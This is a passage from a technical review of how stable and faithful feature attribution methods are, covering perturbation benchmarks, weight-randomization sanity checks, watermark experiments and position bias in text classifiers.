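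Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods like LIME, which query the model on altered inputs, are less stable than methods based on gradients. But some of that difference may come from random sampling, since two LIME runs on the same input already disagree. Dividing that disagreement by the tiny distance between two similar inputs produces a very high ratio.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that traces the difference between an input and a baseline back through the network. They used 512 photographs that the network had classified correctly. When they changed every pixel at random by 8 brightness levels, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. Changes designed to disrupt the explanation had a much larger effect, though they affected integrated gradients least. In one photograph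 of a truck, such a change moved the highlighted area to a cloud above it, but the network still recognised the truck.

The random changes altered the maps less than the 30% figure suggests. Ghorbani and colleagues note that these changes mainly affected small patches and left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The top 1,000 pixels are about 2% of such an image, so which pixels make the top 1,000 can change a lot while the map still highlights the same object.

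### Adding a constant to every input

Some changes to the input should make no difference, such as recording temperatures in kelvin instead of degrees Celsius, which adds 273.15 to every value. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built a test on this idea in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*.

For example, suppose a model multiplies its single input by 2. If the input is 3, the output is 6. A second model receives the same data with 10 added, so its input is 13. It has the same weight of 2 but also adds a bias of −20, so its output is $2 \times 13 - 20 = 6$. The two models give the same output for every data point.

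| | Original model | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 13 |
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 26 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of 0 for both | 6 | 26 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of 0 for the original and 10 for the twin | 6 | 6 |

For a linear model, integrated gradients multiplies the weight by the input's distance from the baseline. The twin's score of 26 satisfies completeness because it equals the difference between the twin's output of 6 and its output of −20 at an input of 0. But an input of 0 to the twin corresponds to −10 in the original data, so the two scores compare the same case with different reference points. Moving the baseline by the same 10 as the data removes the discrepancy.

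Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on two versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took values from −1 to 0, with its biases adjusted to keep every prediction the same. A baseline of zero is a black image in the first version and a white one in the second. The two networks had identical gradient maps, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps. Integrated gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data, because that value shifts with the other pixel values.

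Whether this repair works depends on the kind of shift. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern, rather than a single number, to every image, all the baselines they tried for integrated gradients failed, and the checks appeared in the explanation. A baseline with the same pattern added would have worked, since the method depends only on the path from baseline to input. But a user would have to know about the pattern to choose that baseline.

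Other routine data preparation can affect explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites experiments in which steps such as grouping ages into bands changed SHAP's feature importances, even when the trained classifier stayed the same. But grouping, unlike a constant shift, removes information, so some change in the explanation may be justified.

### Rotated, brightened and compressed photographs

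Many stability tests include cases where altering the input also changes the prediction. The explanation should then change too, since it explains a different answer. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) excludes these cases by comparing two explanations only if the network's top class is the same before and after the alteration.

The benchmark uses four network designs and about 70,000 images from three datasets. It alters each image in five ways: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and heavy JPEG compression. The explanation methods are Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP, which estimates SHAP-style scores from gradients. The benchmark scores each pair of explanations by averaging SSIM, Spearman rank correlation and the Jaccard index for the top 100 values.

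| Method | SSIM, ImageNet | Rank correlation, ImageNet | Top-100 Jaccard, ImageNet | Overall, ImageNet | Overall, CIFAR-10 | Overall, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

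The rank correlations in this table are lower than the published ones because the table uses the ordinary scale, from −1 to 1. The benchmark rescales correlations to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no relation. The published rank correlations appear to be on that scale, since the published overall scores match the benchmark's formula only if they are. Integrated gradients' published 0.60 on ImageNet is then an ordinary correlation of 0.21. For every method except Grad-CAM, the pixel rankings before and after an alteration were only weakly related.

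Grad-CAM had the highest overall score for every combination of dataset and network. Part of its advantage comes from its coarse grid, which had about 7 by 7 cells here, so small local changes averaged out before they reached the map.

The results by type of alteration are less reliable. Leaving out LIME, the average score was 0.50 for rotations and shifts, 0.56 for brightness and noise, and 0.58 for compression. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar infer that geometric changes are the most disruptive. But if a dog moves to another part of the picture, a good explanation should move with it, a property that *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) and other work call equivariance. If a point is 100 pixels from the centre, a 15-degree rotation moves it about 26 pixels. The benchmark compares maps position by position, and its paper describes no step for realigning them first, so it would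 penalize a map for correctly following the dog.

The paper's figures for how many pairs passed the filter also contradict each other. For any network and dataset, at most 0.6% of pairs passed after the sideways shift, 9% after brightening and 12% after compression. Even with the highest rates reported for rotation (88%) and noise (94%), the average over all five alterations could not exceed 41%, but the paper gives 63% for ImageNet. The paper acknowledges that its geometric score comes almost entirely from rotation. Its filter also ignores confidence, so a pair can pass even if the probability of "dog" falls from 0.95 to 0.40.

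Which method looks most stable can also depend on how stability is measured. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten methods on medical images. Under ordinary noise, such as compression or lower contrast, some methods kept the same region highlighted, while others did better at preserving the values of individual pixels. A doctor deciding where to take a biopsy would care mostly about the region.

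### Errors in tabular data

For a bank, the relevant changes are rounding errors and out-of-date records. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, simulate these by adding random noise to each number in proportion to its size. They then compute an index of stability:

$$\text{index} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{average weighted change in the scores}}{\text{weighted size of the original scores}}\right)$$

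The weights are proportional to 1 for the top feature, ½ for the next, ⅓ for the one after that, and so on. In the loan example at the start of this report, the scores were −0.20 for debt, −0.12 for missed payments, 0.05 for income and 0.02 for years in the job. If noise changes debt's score by 0.02 on average and the others by 0.01, the index is about 0.89. If debt's score changes by 0.10 instead, the index falls to about 0.61.

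Văduva and colleagues applied the index to four kinds of tree-based model, using data on customer departures, credit risk and staff turnover. Stability varied with the model's complexity and with whether they had balanced the training data by adding artificial examples of the rarer outcome. The index has two weaknesses. It includes noisy copies whose prediction changed, and it barely falls when two nearly equal top features trade places.

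An average like this can be low even when the worst-case ratio is very high. Tree models change their output in steps, for instance at an income of $52,050. Two applicants on either side of a step can get different explanations however close their incomes are, so the ratio has no upper limit. But most rounding errors don't cross an important step, so the average change may be small. A bank that wants to know how often data errors will change its stated reasons needs the average, though an applicant who compares her letter with a neighbour's may encounter the worst case.

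In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) evaluated LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time on 32 datasets. They compared cases that every model got right with cases that every model got wrong. Explanations were not consistently better for the correct predictions, and their quality seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features.

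### When a stable explanation would be wrong

In the example where the model outputs the larger of two risks, both gradients are correct. With risks of 0.500 and 0.499, only debt affects the model's output, and after the change only missed payments do. An explanation that stayed the same would be wrong about the slope in at least one of the two cases. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own results, saying that the maps accurately show the network's slopes and that the network itself is fragile.

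Whether an explanation should be stable depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an engineer looking for faults may want to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone using the model to learn about the world needs the influences that persist across similar cases, and may reasonably want an explanation that is more stable than the model.

Some newer measures allow for changes in the model's behaviour. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, the output or the model's internal activity. Dividing by the change in internal activity is useful when a model reaches the same output in a different way, since a large change in the explanation may then be justified. *There is More to Attention* (2025) describes a measure that penalizes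 a change in the explanation only if the model's local behaviour has stayed the same.

*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Hanxiao Tan, WACV 2025) checks whether the same parts of an image affect both the prediction and the explanation. The test divides the image into 15 to 20 regions and hides random combinations of them 5,000 times. It estimates how much each region affects the predicted probability and the explanation, then calculates the rank correlation between the two sets of estimates.

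Almost every method averaged above 0.6 on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, DeepLIFT scored 0.35 and Grad-CAM only 0.05, about the same as random explanations. Grad-CAM's stability in the image benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that its maps change when they should. Its low CIFAR-10 score may partly reflect the size of the photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide and leave it very few cells to work with. It did relatively well on larger ImageNet photographs with a different network. Tan also acknowledges that hiding many regions at once produces images unlike any the network saw in training.

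Stability can also conflict with usefulness. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some models no feature attribution can both vary continuously with the input and always point people towards a better outcome. Suppose a lender approves requests below $10,000 or above $20,000 and refuses those in between, and applicants can change their request by at most $6,000. Someone asking for $12,000 has to ask for less, so the attribution score for the amount should be negative, while someone asking for $18,000 has to ask for more, so the score should be positive. Unless the score jumps, it must be zero somewhere between them, and an applicant at that point gets no advice even though a change would help.

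### What smoothing gains and loses

The most common remedy for unstable gradients is to average them. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

$$e(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast this average can change. The limit is proportional to the model's steepest gradient divided by $\sigma$, the width of the noise, so doubling $\sigma$ halves the limit. The limit does not depend on the number of features.

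In the example of the two risks, the plain gradient jumped from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, SmoothGrad gives scores of about (0.503, 0.497) before the change and (0.497, 0.503) after it, and the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 6. But the scores no longer describe the model at that exact point. Before the change, missed payments get a score of 0.497, even though a tiny reduction in them would not affect the risk.

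Sarpong and Commey explain that SmoothGrad's scores are the exact gradient of a different model, whose output is the original model's output averaged over the noise added to the input. This holds only if the gradients keep their signs. Some versions average the gradients' absolute values, and the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, estimate how far such methods depart from the original network. They score each map for fine detail and define the gap as the difference between its score and the plain gradient's. For a small ReLU network, the plain gradient scored 0.390 and SmoothGrad 0.286, a gap of 0.104. On two standard ImageNet networks, Grad-CAM had the largest gap of the methods tested. The measure treats the plain gradient as correct by definition. It can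 also miss errors, because two maps with the same amount of detail in different places have no gap.

Too much smoothing can also hide differences between models. As *SAM* (2020) increased the smoothing in SmoothGrad's explanation of one network's prediction, the map became more and more like a second network's map for a different prediction.

Another option is to smooth the network itself. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) replaces ReLU with a rounded version when computing the explanation. This makes the maps much harder to disrupt, but the explanation again describes a slightly different model. Mehrpanah and colleagues train the network with the rounded function from the start. That network's plain gradient had a detail score of 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU network, and the gap was zero because the explanation describes the network in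 use.

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small harmful changes to its inputs, has a similar effect. In the *SAM* experiments, the rank correlation between gradient maps before and after adding noise was about 36 times as high for networks trained this way as for ordinary ones. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ordinary networks' average must have been below 0.03. But *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training, while making explanations more stable relative to changes in the input, can make them less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training reduced this problem. All these training methods produce a new model, so they cannot stabilize the explanation of a decision a bank has already made with the old one.

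## Whether explanations change when the model's reasons change

Suppose the bank retrains its loan model so that it no longer uses missed payments. If the explanation method still gives missed payments a score of −0.12, that score cannot describe the model, however stable it is under rounding errors. Testing an explanation method this way requires a model whose reasons have definitely changed, but nobody knows the reasons of an ordinary model. Researchers therefore either destroy what a model has learned, so that its old reasons are gone, or train models on data built to give them a particular reason.

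### Randomizing weights and shuffling labels

Training stores what a network has learned in its weights, the numbers that it adjusts. Adebayo and colleagues overwrote the weights with random ones and checked whether the saliency maps changed:

1. Compute the trained network's saliency map for a photograph.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map for the same photograph again.
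3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until nothing learned remains.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the rest intact. The networks were Inception v3, which was large and classified photographs, and several small ones that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the training images right. Such a network can only have memorized the labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the explanation reveals nothing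 about how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This method produces cleaner maps by setting negative values to zero whenever the gradient calculation passes back through a ReLU. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map did change, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a person looking at it would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

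With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of the network were randomized. The map's rank correlation with the original stayed high if the signs of the scores were ignored, but if the signs were included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

### Why the outline survives

The mixed result follows from the formulas. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, and integrated gradients does much the same when the baseline is black. A black pixel therefore scores zero regardless of the model's weights.

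Suppose 80% of an image is black and the rest white, roughly as in a picture of a digit, and two networks have unrelated gradients. If the signs are ignored, all the black pixels tie at zero in both maps and all the white ones rank above them, so the rank correlation is about 0.98. If the signs are kept, the white pixels fall at random at the top or bottom of each ranking, so the correlation is about 0.

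Integrated gradients passes the test only when the map includes signs, as Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in a 2018 reply. The signed version is the fairer test of this method, because the sign shows whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction. But software often draws the map without signs, so users see the version that fails.

Multiplying by the input does not explain why maps trace edges in photographs with no black background. For that, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single layer, which slides a filter of 3 by 3 weights over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel $p$ is

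$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in N(p)} a_q\, w_{q-p}$$

where $N(p)$ is the block of nine positions centred on $p$, $w_{q-p}$ is the filter weight that connects pixel $p$ to position $q$, and $a_q$ is 1 if the ReLU at $q$ lets the signal through and 0 if it blocks it. In an even patch of sky, the filter responds in the same way everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, some positions switch on and others off, and the gradient differs from its surroundings. This happens with a random filter too, so the map can show the bird's outline before the network has learned anything.

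Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that people also notice edges first. Maps that emphasize edges will therefore tend to look sensible whether or not they reflect the model.

### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that similar maps may be correct for both the trained and the untrained network. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to it, and a correct map would highlight it. Many ImageNet photographs likewise show one centred object. They call the task a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers use to test the method.

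They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than an untrained one:

- They deleted the lower half of about half the digits, and a network learned to tell cut digits from whole ones.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
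- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from one group of five classes, which included espresso, so the network had to ignore the other photograph. It reached about 77% accuracy.

Guided backpropagation now passed. In the examples with added shapes and paired photographs, its maps for the trained network highlighted the object that determined the label, while its maps for the random network did not single it out. The plain gradient did equally well.

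These examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, though Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and gave no similarity scores. The examples do not show that the method is reliable for ordinary photographs of one object. If its maps for those photographs look the same before and after training, a user cannot tell from them whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method that ignores the model is useless for explaining it. They worry that the test may be too weak for choosing between methods, because both methods they tried pass it when the task is suitable.

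The results also depend on the network's design. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and smoothed versions of both on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored each combination out of 7 on visual criteria, such as whether the map of a fully randomized detector still traced edges. All four methods scored 7 on the detector EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on another, SSD. On a third, Faster R-CNN, both versions of integrated gradients scored 5 and both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1. The scores rest on only 15 images, but the network's design explains why guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0. That detector has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to set to zero and gives the same map as the plain gradient.

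### What should stay the same after randomization

Even a perfectly faithful map should sometimes stay similar after randomization. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* splits the network $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$ into lower layers $\phi$, which stay intact, and upper layers $g$, which are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights. The lake should therefore score close to zero both before and after randomization.

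Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a random layer, and every unit in one group is at least five times as active as any unit in the other. When the strong group's total contribution to the next unit is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it at most about 6% of the time. So the parts of a photograph that activate the lower layers most will usually still dominate the map after randomization.

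In some networks, randomizing a layer barely changes the output. Skip connections copy a layer's input past the layer, so much of the signal bypasses the random weights. When the researchers randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained closely correlated with the original scores. An accurate explanation should then stay almost the same, but it would do worse on the test as a result.

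The paper also tests the methods by blurring the 30 patches of a photograph that each method's map scores highest and measuring how far the prediction falls. Averaged over 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation found more influential patches than the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Blurred photographs are unlike those the network saw in training, so this result doesn't settle which method is best. But it is a strong reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change, especially since random noise gets an excellent score on that measure. The paper recommends using randomization only to check whether the weights affect the explanation at all.

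Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) also presents. Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for model parameter randomization test) reduces the influence of noise by repeated sampling. Efficient MPRT does without a similarity measure and records how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, gives the formula as

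$$\Psi = \frac{\xi(e_{\text{random}}) - \xi(e_{\text{trained}})}{\xi(e_{\text{trained}})}$$

where $\xi$ measures the complexity of a map. If complexity rises from 4 to 5, the score is 0.25. This version no longer rewards a method merely for producing unrelated noise before and after. However, it assumes that a trained network's map should be simpler than a random network's, which need not be true if the network relies on many scattered details.

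### The test in recent work

Researchers still use randomization widely, though some take these problems more seriously than others. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, tested 40 photographs of apple leaves and found that the rank correlation between old and new maps fell.

| Layers randomized | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
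| Further blocks | 0.15–0.29 | 0.20–0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The study concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because much of its map depends on the structure of the image. That is a reasonable warning for anyone using these maps to find lesions. But the lower layers were intact in the first two rows, so some of the similarity between maps may be legitimate.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied the test to a weather-forecasting network, comparing the network's integrated-gradients maps with those of five randomized copies. The method did fairly well, both on 50 randomly chosen predictions and on the 50 with the largest errors. Because it has a poor reputation on photographs, this result supports the view that the outcome depends on the model and the task.

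How researchers measure the change can also determine the result. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the noise problem, but it ranks pixels by the absolute size of their scores, which can make unrelated maps look alike when much of the image is dark. *LAYER* (2025), a study of medical images from people with low back pain, treats a significant drop in average saliency as confirmation that its scores depend on learned weights. The drop shows that the weights affect the size of the scores, but all the scores could shrink together while their order stayed the same. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) adds a test in which the map should change when the image's pixels are shuffled, but an edge detector would easily pass it.

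*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the weight test only to supplement other evidence, which is probably the most defensible use of such tests. Sarpong and Commey call them necessary but not sufficient.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the comparison with random networks to any kind of explanation. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond. The paper similarly analyses a language network with random weights and finds internal activity that seems to track whether film reviews are positive. Other researchers had obtained plausible results from random networks with several techniques, including sparse autoencoders. The paper proposes a significance test in which a finding counts only if it stands out from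 the results of the same analysis on randomized copies of the network. When the paper applies this test to simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, some findings disappear and the remaining effects become much smaller.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Randomization can show whether training affects an explanation, but not whether the explanation identifies what the model learned. To test that, researchers plant a pattern in the training data for the model to learn, so that they know one of the model's reasons in advance.

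*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) checked a famous success of explanation methods. In 2019, researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes a prediction's score back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the watermark turned out to be far more common in that class. Many people concluded that such explanations reveal when a model has learned a shortcut.

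Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three versions of the dataset:

- **Clue:** the same translucent watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- **No clue:** it was on half of each.
- **Absent:** no photograph had it.

They trained networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starts. To confirm that the watermark had become a reason for the networks' decisions, they measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a network rates a random dog image as more dog-like than a random cat image.

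| Trained on | Tested on clue | Tested on no clue | Tested on absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| No clue | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained with the watermark as a clue performed much worse without it, so they relied on it. Those trained on evenly distributed watermarks performed about equally well in every test. If attribution methods reveal what a network has learned, they should score the watermark much higher for the first group than for the second.

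It scored only slightly higher. With all five methods tested, a pixel in the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, regardless of how the network had been trained. The table compares how much of the variation in the area's importance came from the watermark being present in the test image and how much came from whether it had been a clue in training. It also shows how the watermark affected the area's importance when Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding.

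| Method | Presence in the image | Clue or no clue in training | Effect with colours reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | Still raised it |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | Mostly lowered it |
| GradientSHAP | 63% | 2% | Lowered it |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | Lowered it |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | Still raised it |
| Edge detector | 39% | 0% | Still raised it |
| Raw brightness | 51% | 0% | Lowered it |

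Deconvolution is related to guided backpropagation, and the two LRP rows are variants that use different rules to divide the score. The last two rows involve no model, but their figures are in much the same range as the others.

The 2% to 3% figure slightly overstates the failure because it is a share of all the variation, most of which comes from comparing images with and without the watermark. On watermarked images alone, the methods separate the two kinds of network somewhat better. The difference was also in the right direction and highly significant for every method. But Clark and colleagues found the distributions for the two kinds of network hard to tell apart by eye, so a map of one photograph would give a user almost no evidence of a shortcut.

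The watermark received the highest importance scores in networks trained on photographs without watermarks. Some of that importance may be warranted, because the watermark evidently disrupted these networks' predictions. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the photographs had watermarks.

In the reversed coding, 1 stands for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The photographs look the same and the networks perform equally well, but three of the five methods (integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and LRP-ε) now mostly gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was there. This may be because the first two multiply by a pixel's distance from a baseline, and LRP-ε often roughly multiplies by the pixel's value. A bright watermark has high numbers in the usual coding and low ones in the reversed coding, so its scores fall if the baseline is at or near zero.

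Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with brightness, using 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the version with a clue, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the version without one, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The AUROC of networks trained with the clue fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the clue was removed. The researchers then measured what share of the importance each explanation method assigned to lightness rather than to hue and saturation. Four of the five methods assigned lightness a larger share in brighter pictures and a smaller share in darker ones, whether or not the networks had been trained with the clue.

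Deconvolution was the only method that gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures when lightness had been a clue, and showed no noticeable difference otherwise. Users would want this behavior, but deconvolution did no better than the other methods on watermarks, so they can't rely on it to succeed elsewhere. The study also tested only one kind of network and ran every method at its default settings.

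### Favourite words and positions

Attribution methods for text have similar tendencies. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, measured these tendencies using language classifiers trained on random data. They generated sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks in random order and assigned the labels at random, so there was nothing to learn. They trained ten copies each of BERT, a widely used language network from 2018, and its 2024 successor ModernBERT, then recorded which item each of six attribution methods ranked highest.

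Since no position or word predicts the label, an unbiased method should name every position about equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The results for position, pooled over the ten copies, include these:

| Method | Random text | BERT | ModernBERT |
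|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | "table", "the" and full stops | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Gradient | Full stops and commas | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient | Varied punctuation | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | "table", "the" and full stops | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | Full stops and commas | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | Varied punctuation | 0.23 | 0.04 |

For ModernBERT on sequences of full stops and commas, the gradient strongly favoured the first position. Integrated gradients selected positions more evenly but favoured full stops over commas. Across all six methods, ModernBERT tended to have less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular words.

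Some of this bias may come from the networks themselves. A classifier with no useful information can still respond more strongly to the first word, and the gradient would then be accurate in showing this. But the methods gave different results for the same networks, so at least some of the methods must have added bias.

Kamp and colleagues also used real sentences, from which the classifiers could learn whether a text described causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six possible orders, so the most important sentence was in each position equally often. The classifiers scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, but BERT's explanations gave more weight to the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. On causal texts, ModernBERT's explanations were only 0.01 from an even spread across positions with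 LIME, but 0.11 with Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that groups words together.

The method that differed most from the others was usually also the most biased. In the random texts, this was true in all six comparisons for position and four of six for words. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an explanation that differs from the others is more likely to be unreliable. But if most methods are close to an even spread, the one furthest from it will almost inevitably be furthest from the others too. Disagreement would not identify the biased methods where most of them share a bias, as they did with the watermark.

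Two common faithfulness scores did not detect the gradient's bias. One measures how the prediction changes when the top-ranked word is removed, and the other measures how it changes when only that word is kept. Both scores were near zero for every method, which is unsurprising because the classifiers had not learned to use any of the words.

### A variable that does not matter

In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) built 24 small tabular datasets, each with two variables. The outcome depended on both variables in half of the datasets and only on the first in the other half. The datasets also varied in how strongly the two variables were correlated and in how many labels were deliberately wrong.

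LIME and a similar method that fits a simple model near the input gave the two variables comparable importance in both halves, which was far too much for the irrelevant one. Ayad and colleagues advise against using either method on data with irrelevant variables. No method matched the intended importances on average across the datasets. Wrong labels had the largest effect on Tree Interpreter, which adds up the changes in a tree's prediction at each split.

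The comparisons are clearest when the variables are uncorrelated. When they are correlated, the benchmark sets the second variable's true importance equal to the correlation, because that variable carries information about the first. But with a correlation of 0.9 and no wrong labels, the decision tree trained on the data did not use the second variable. An explanation that gave this variable a score of zero would be wrong according to the benchmark, even though it would describe the tree correctly.

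### Biases that can be foreseen

A method with a known bias can still be predictable in the sense used here. If a method always adds 0.05 to the score of the first word, the user can subtract it. If it adds 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across models, subtracting the average still leaves a typical error of 0.05.

The effect of colour coding on the watermark can largely be corrected. Anyone who knows that integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from a baseline can predict that bright areas will score highly with a black baseline. They can check by explaining the same photograph with a control network for which the watermark was never a clue, and looking only at the difference between the two explanations. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, though, that difference was small. Correcting for a bias is useful only if the model's reasons affect the scores enough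 to be detected, and detecting that effect here would probably require averaging over many photographs.

The text biases are harder to correct. The gradient's position bias on varied punctuation was 0.44 for BERT and 0.05 for ModernBERT, so a correction measured on one would be badly wrong for the other. The biases also differed between copies of the same network trained from different random starts. The average distance between two copies was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, about as large as the biases themselves. A user would have to measure the bias separately for each trained model, for instance by running the method on texts with their words in random order.

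### What a planted reason proves

Five popular methods barely distinguished networks that relied on a watermark from networks that did not. This one clear failure on a planted reason is enough to refute the general claim that a highlighted watermark shows a learned shortcut. The 2019 finding about horses was correct, but the researchers established it by checking how the watermark was distributed in the data. The map might have looked much the same if the network had not learned the shortcut.

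This reasoning works only if the model relies on the planted reason, which is why the drop from 0.92 to 0.79 matters. In one dataset that Ayad and colleagues built, half of the labels were wrong, and the decision tree based its predictions entirely on the variable that was supposed to be irrelevant. An accurate explanation of that tree would have to identify that variable as the basis for its predictions.

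Success in finding a planted reason proves less, because watermarks, artificial lesions and added shapes usually stand out from their surroundings, and a method that simply favours conspicuous areas will find them. Clark and colleagues warn that such benchmarks can make methods look better than they are, and suggest planting clues that blend into the image. The same caution applies to Yona and Greenfeld's test of guided backpropagation, which used added shapes, although the method also had to ignore the digit next to the shape.

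Unlike these test cases, ordinary models have many reasons at once, most of them weak and correlated. A bank could add an invented column to its training data, make some of the outcomes depend on it, train a copy of its loan model on the result, and check whether its explanation software identifies the column as a reason for the copy's decisions. That would test the software on a model very similar to the one in use. It would not show whether the software correctly separates the effects of debt and missed payments, which tend to rise together, because the bank did not set those effects and so has no known answer to compare with.

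## Explanations from retrained and equally accurate models

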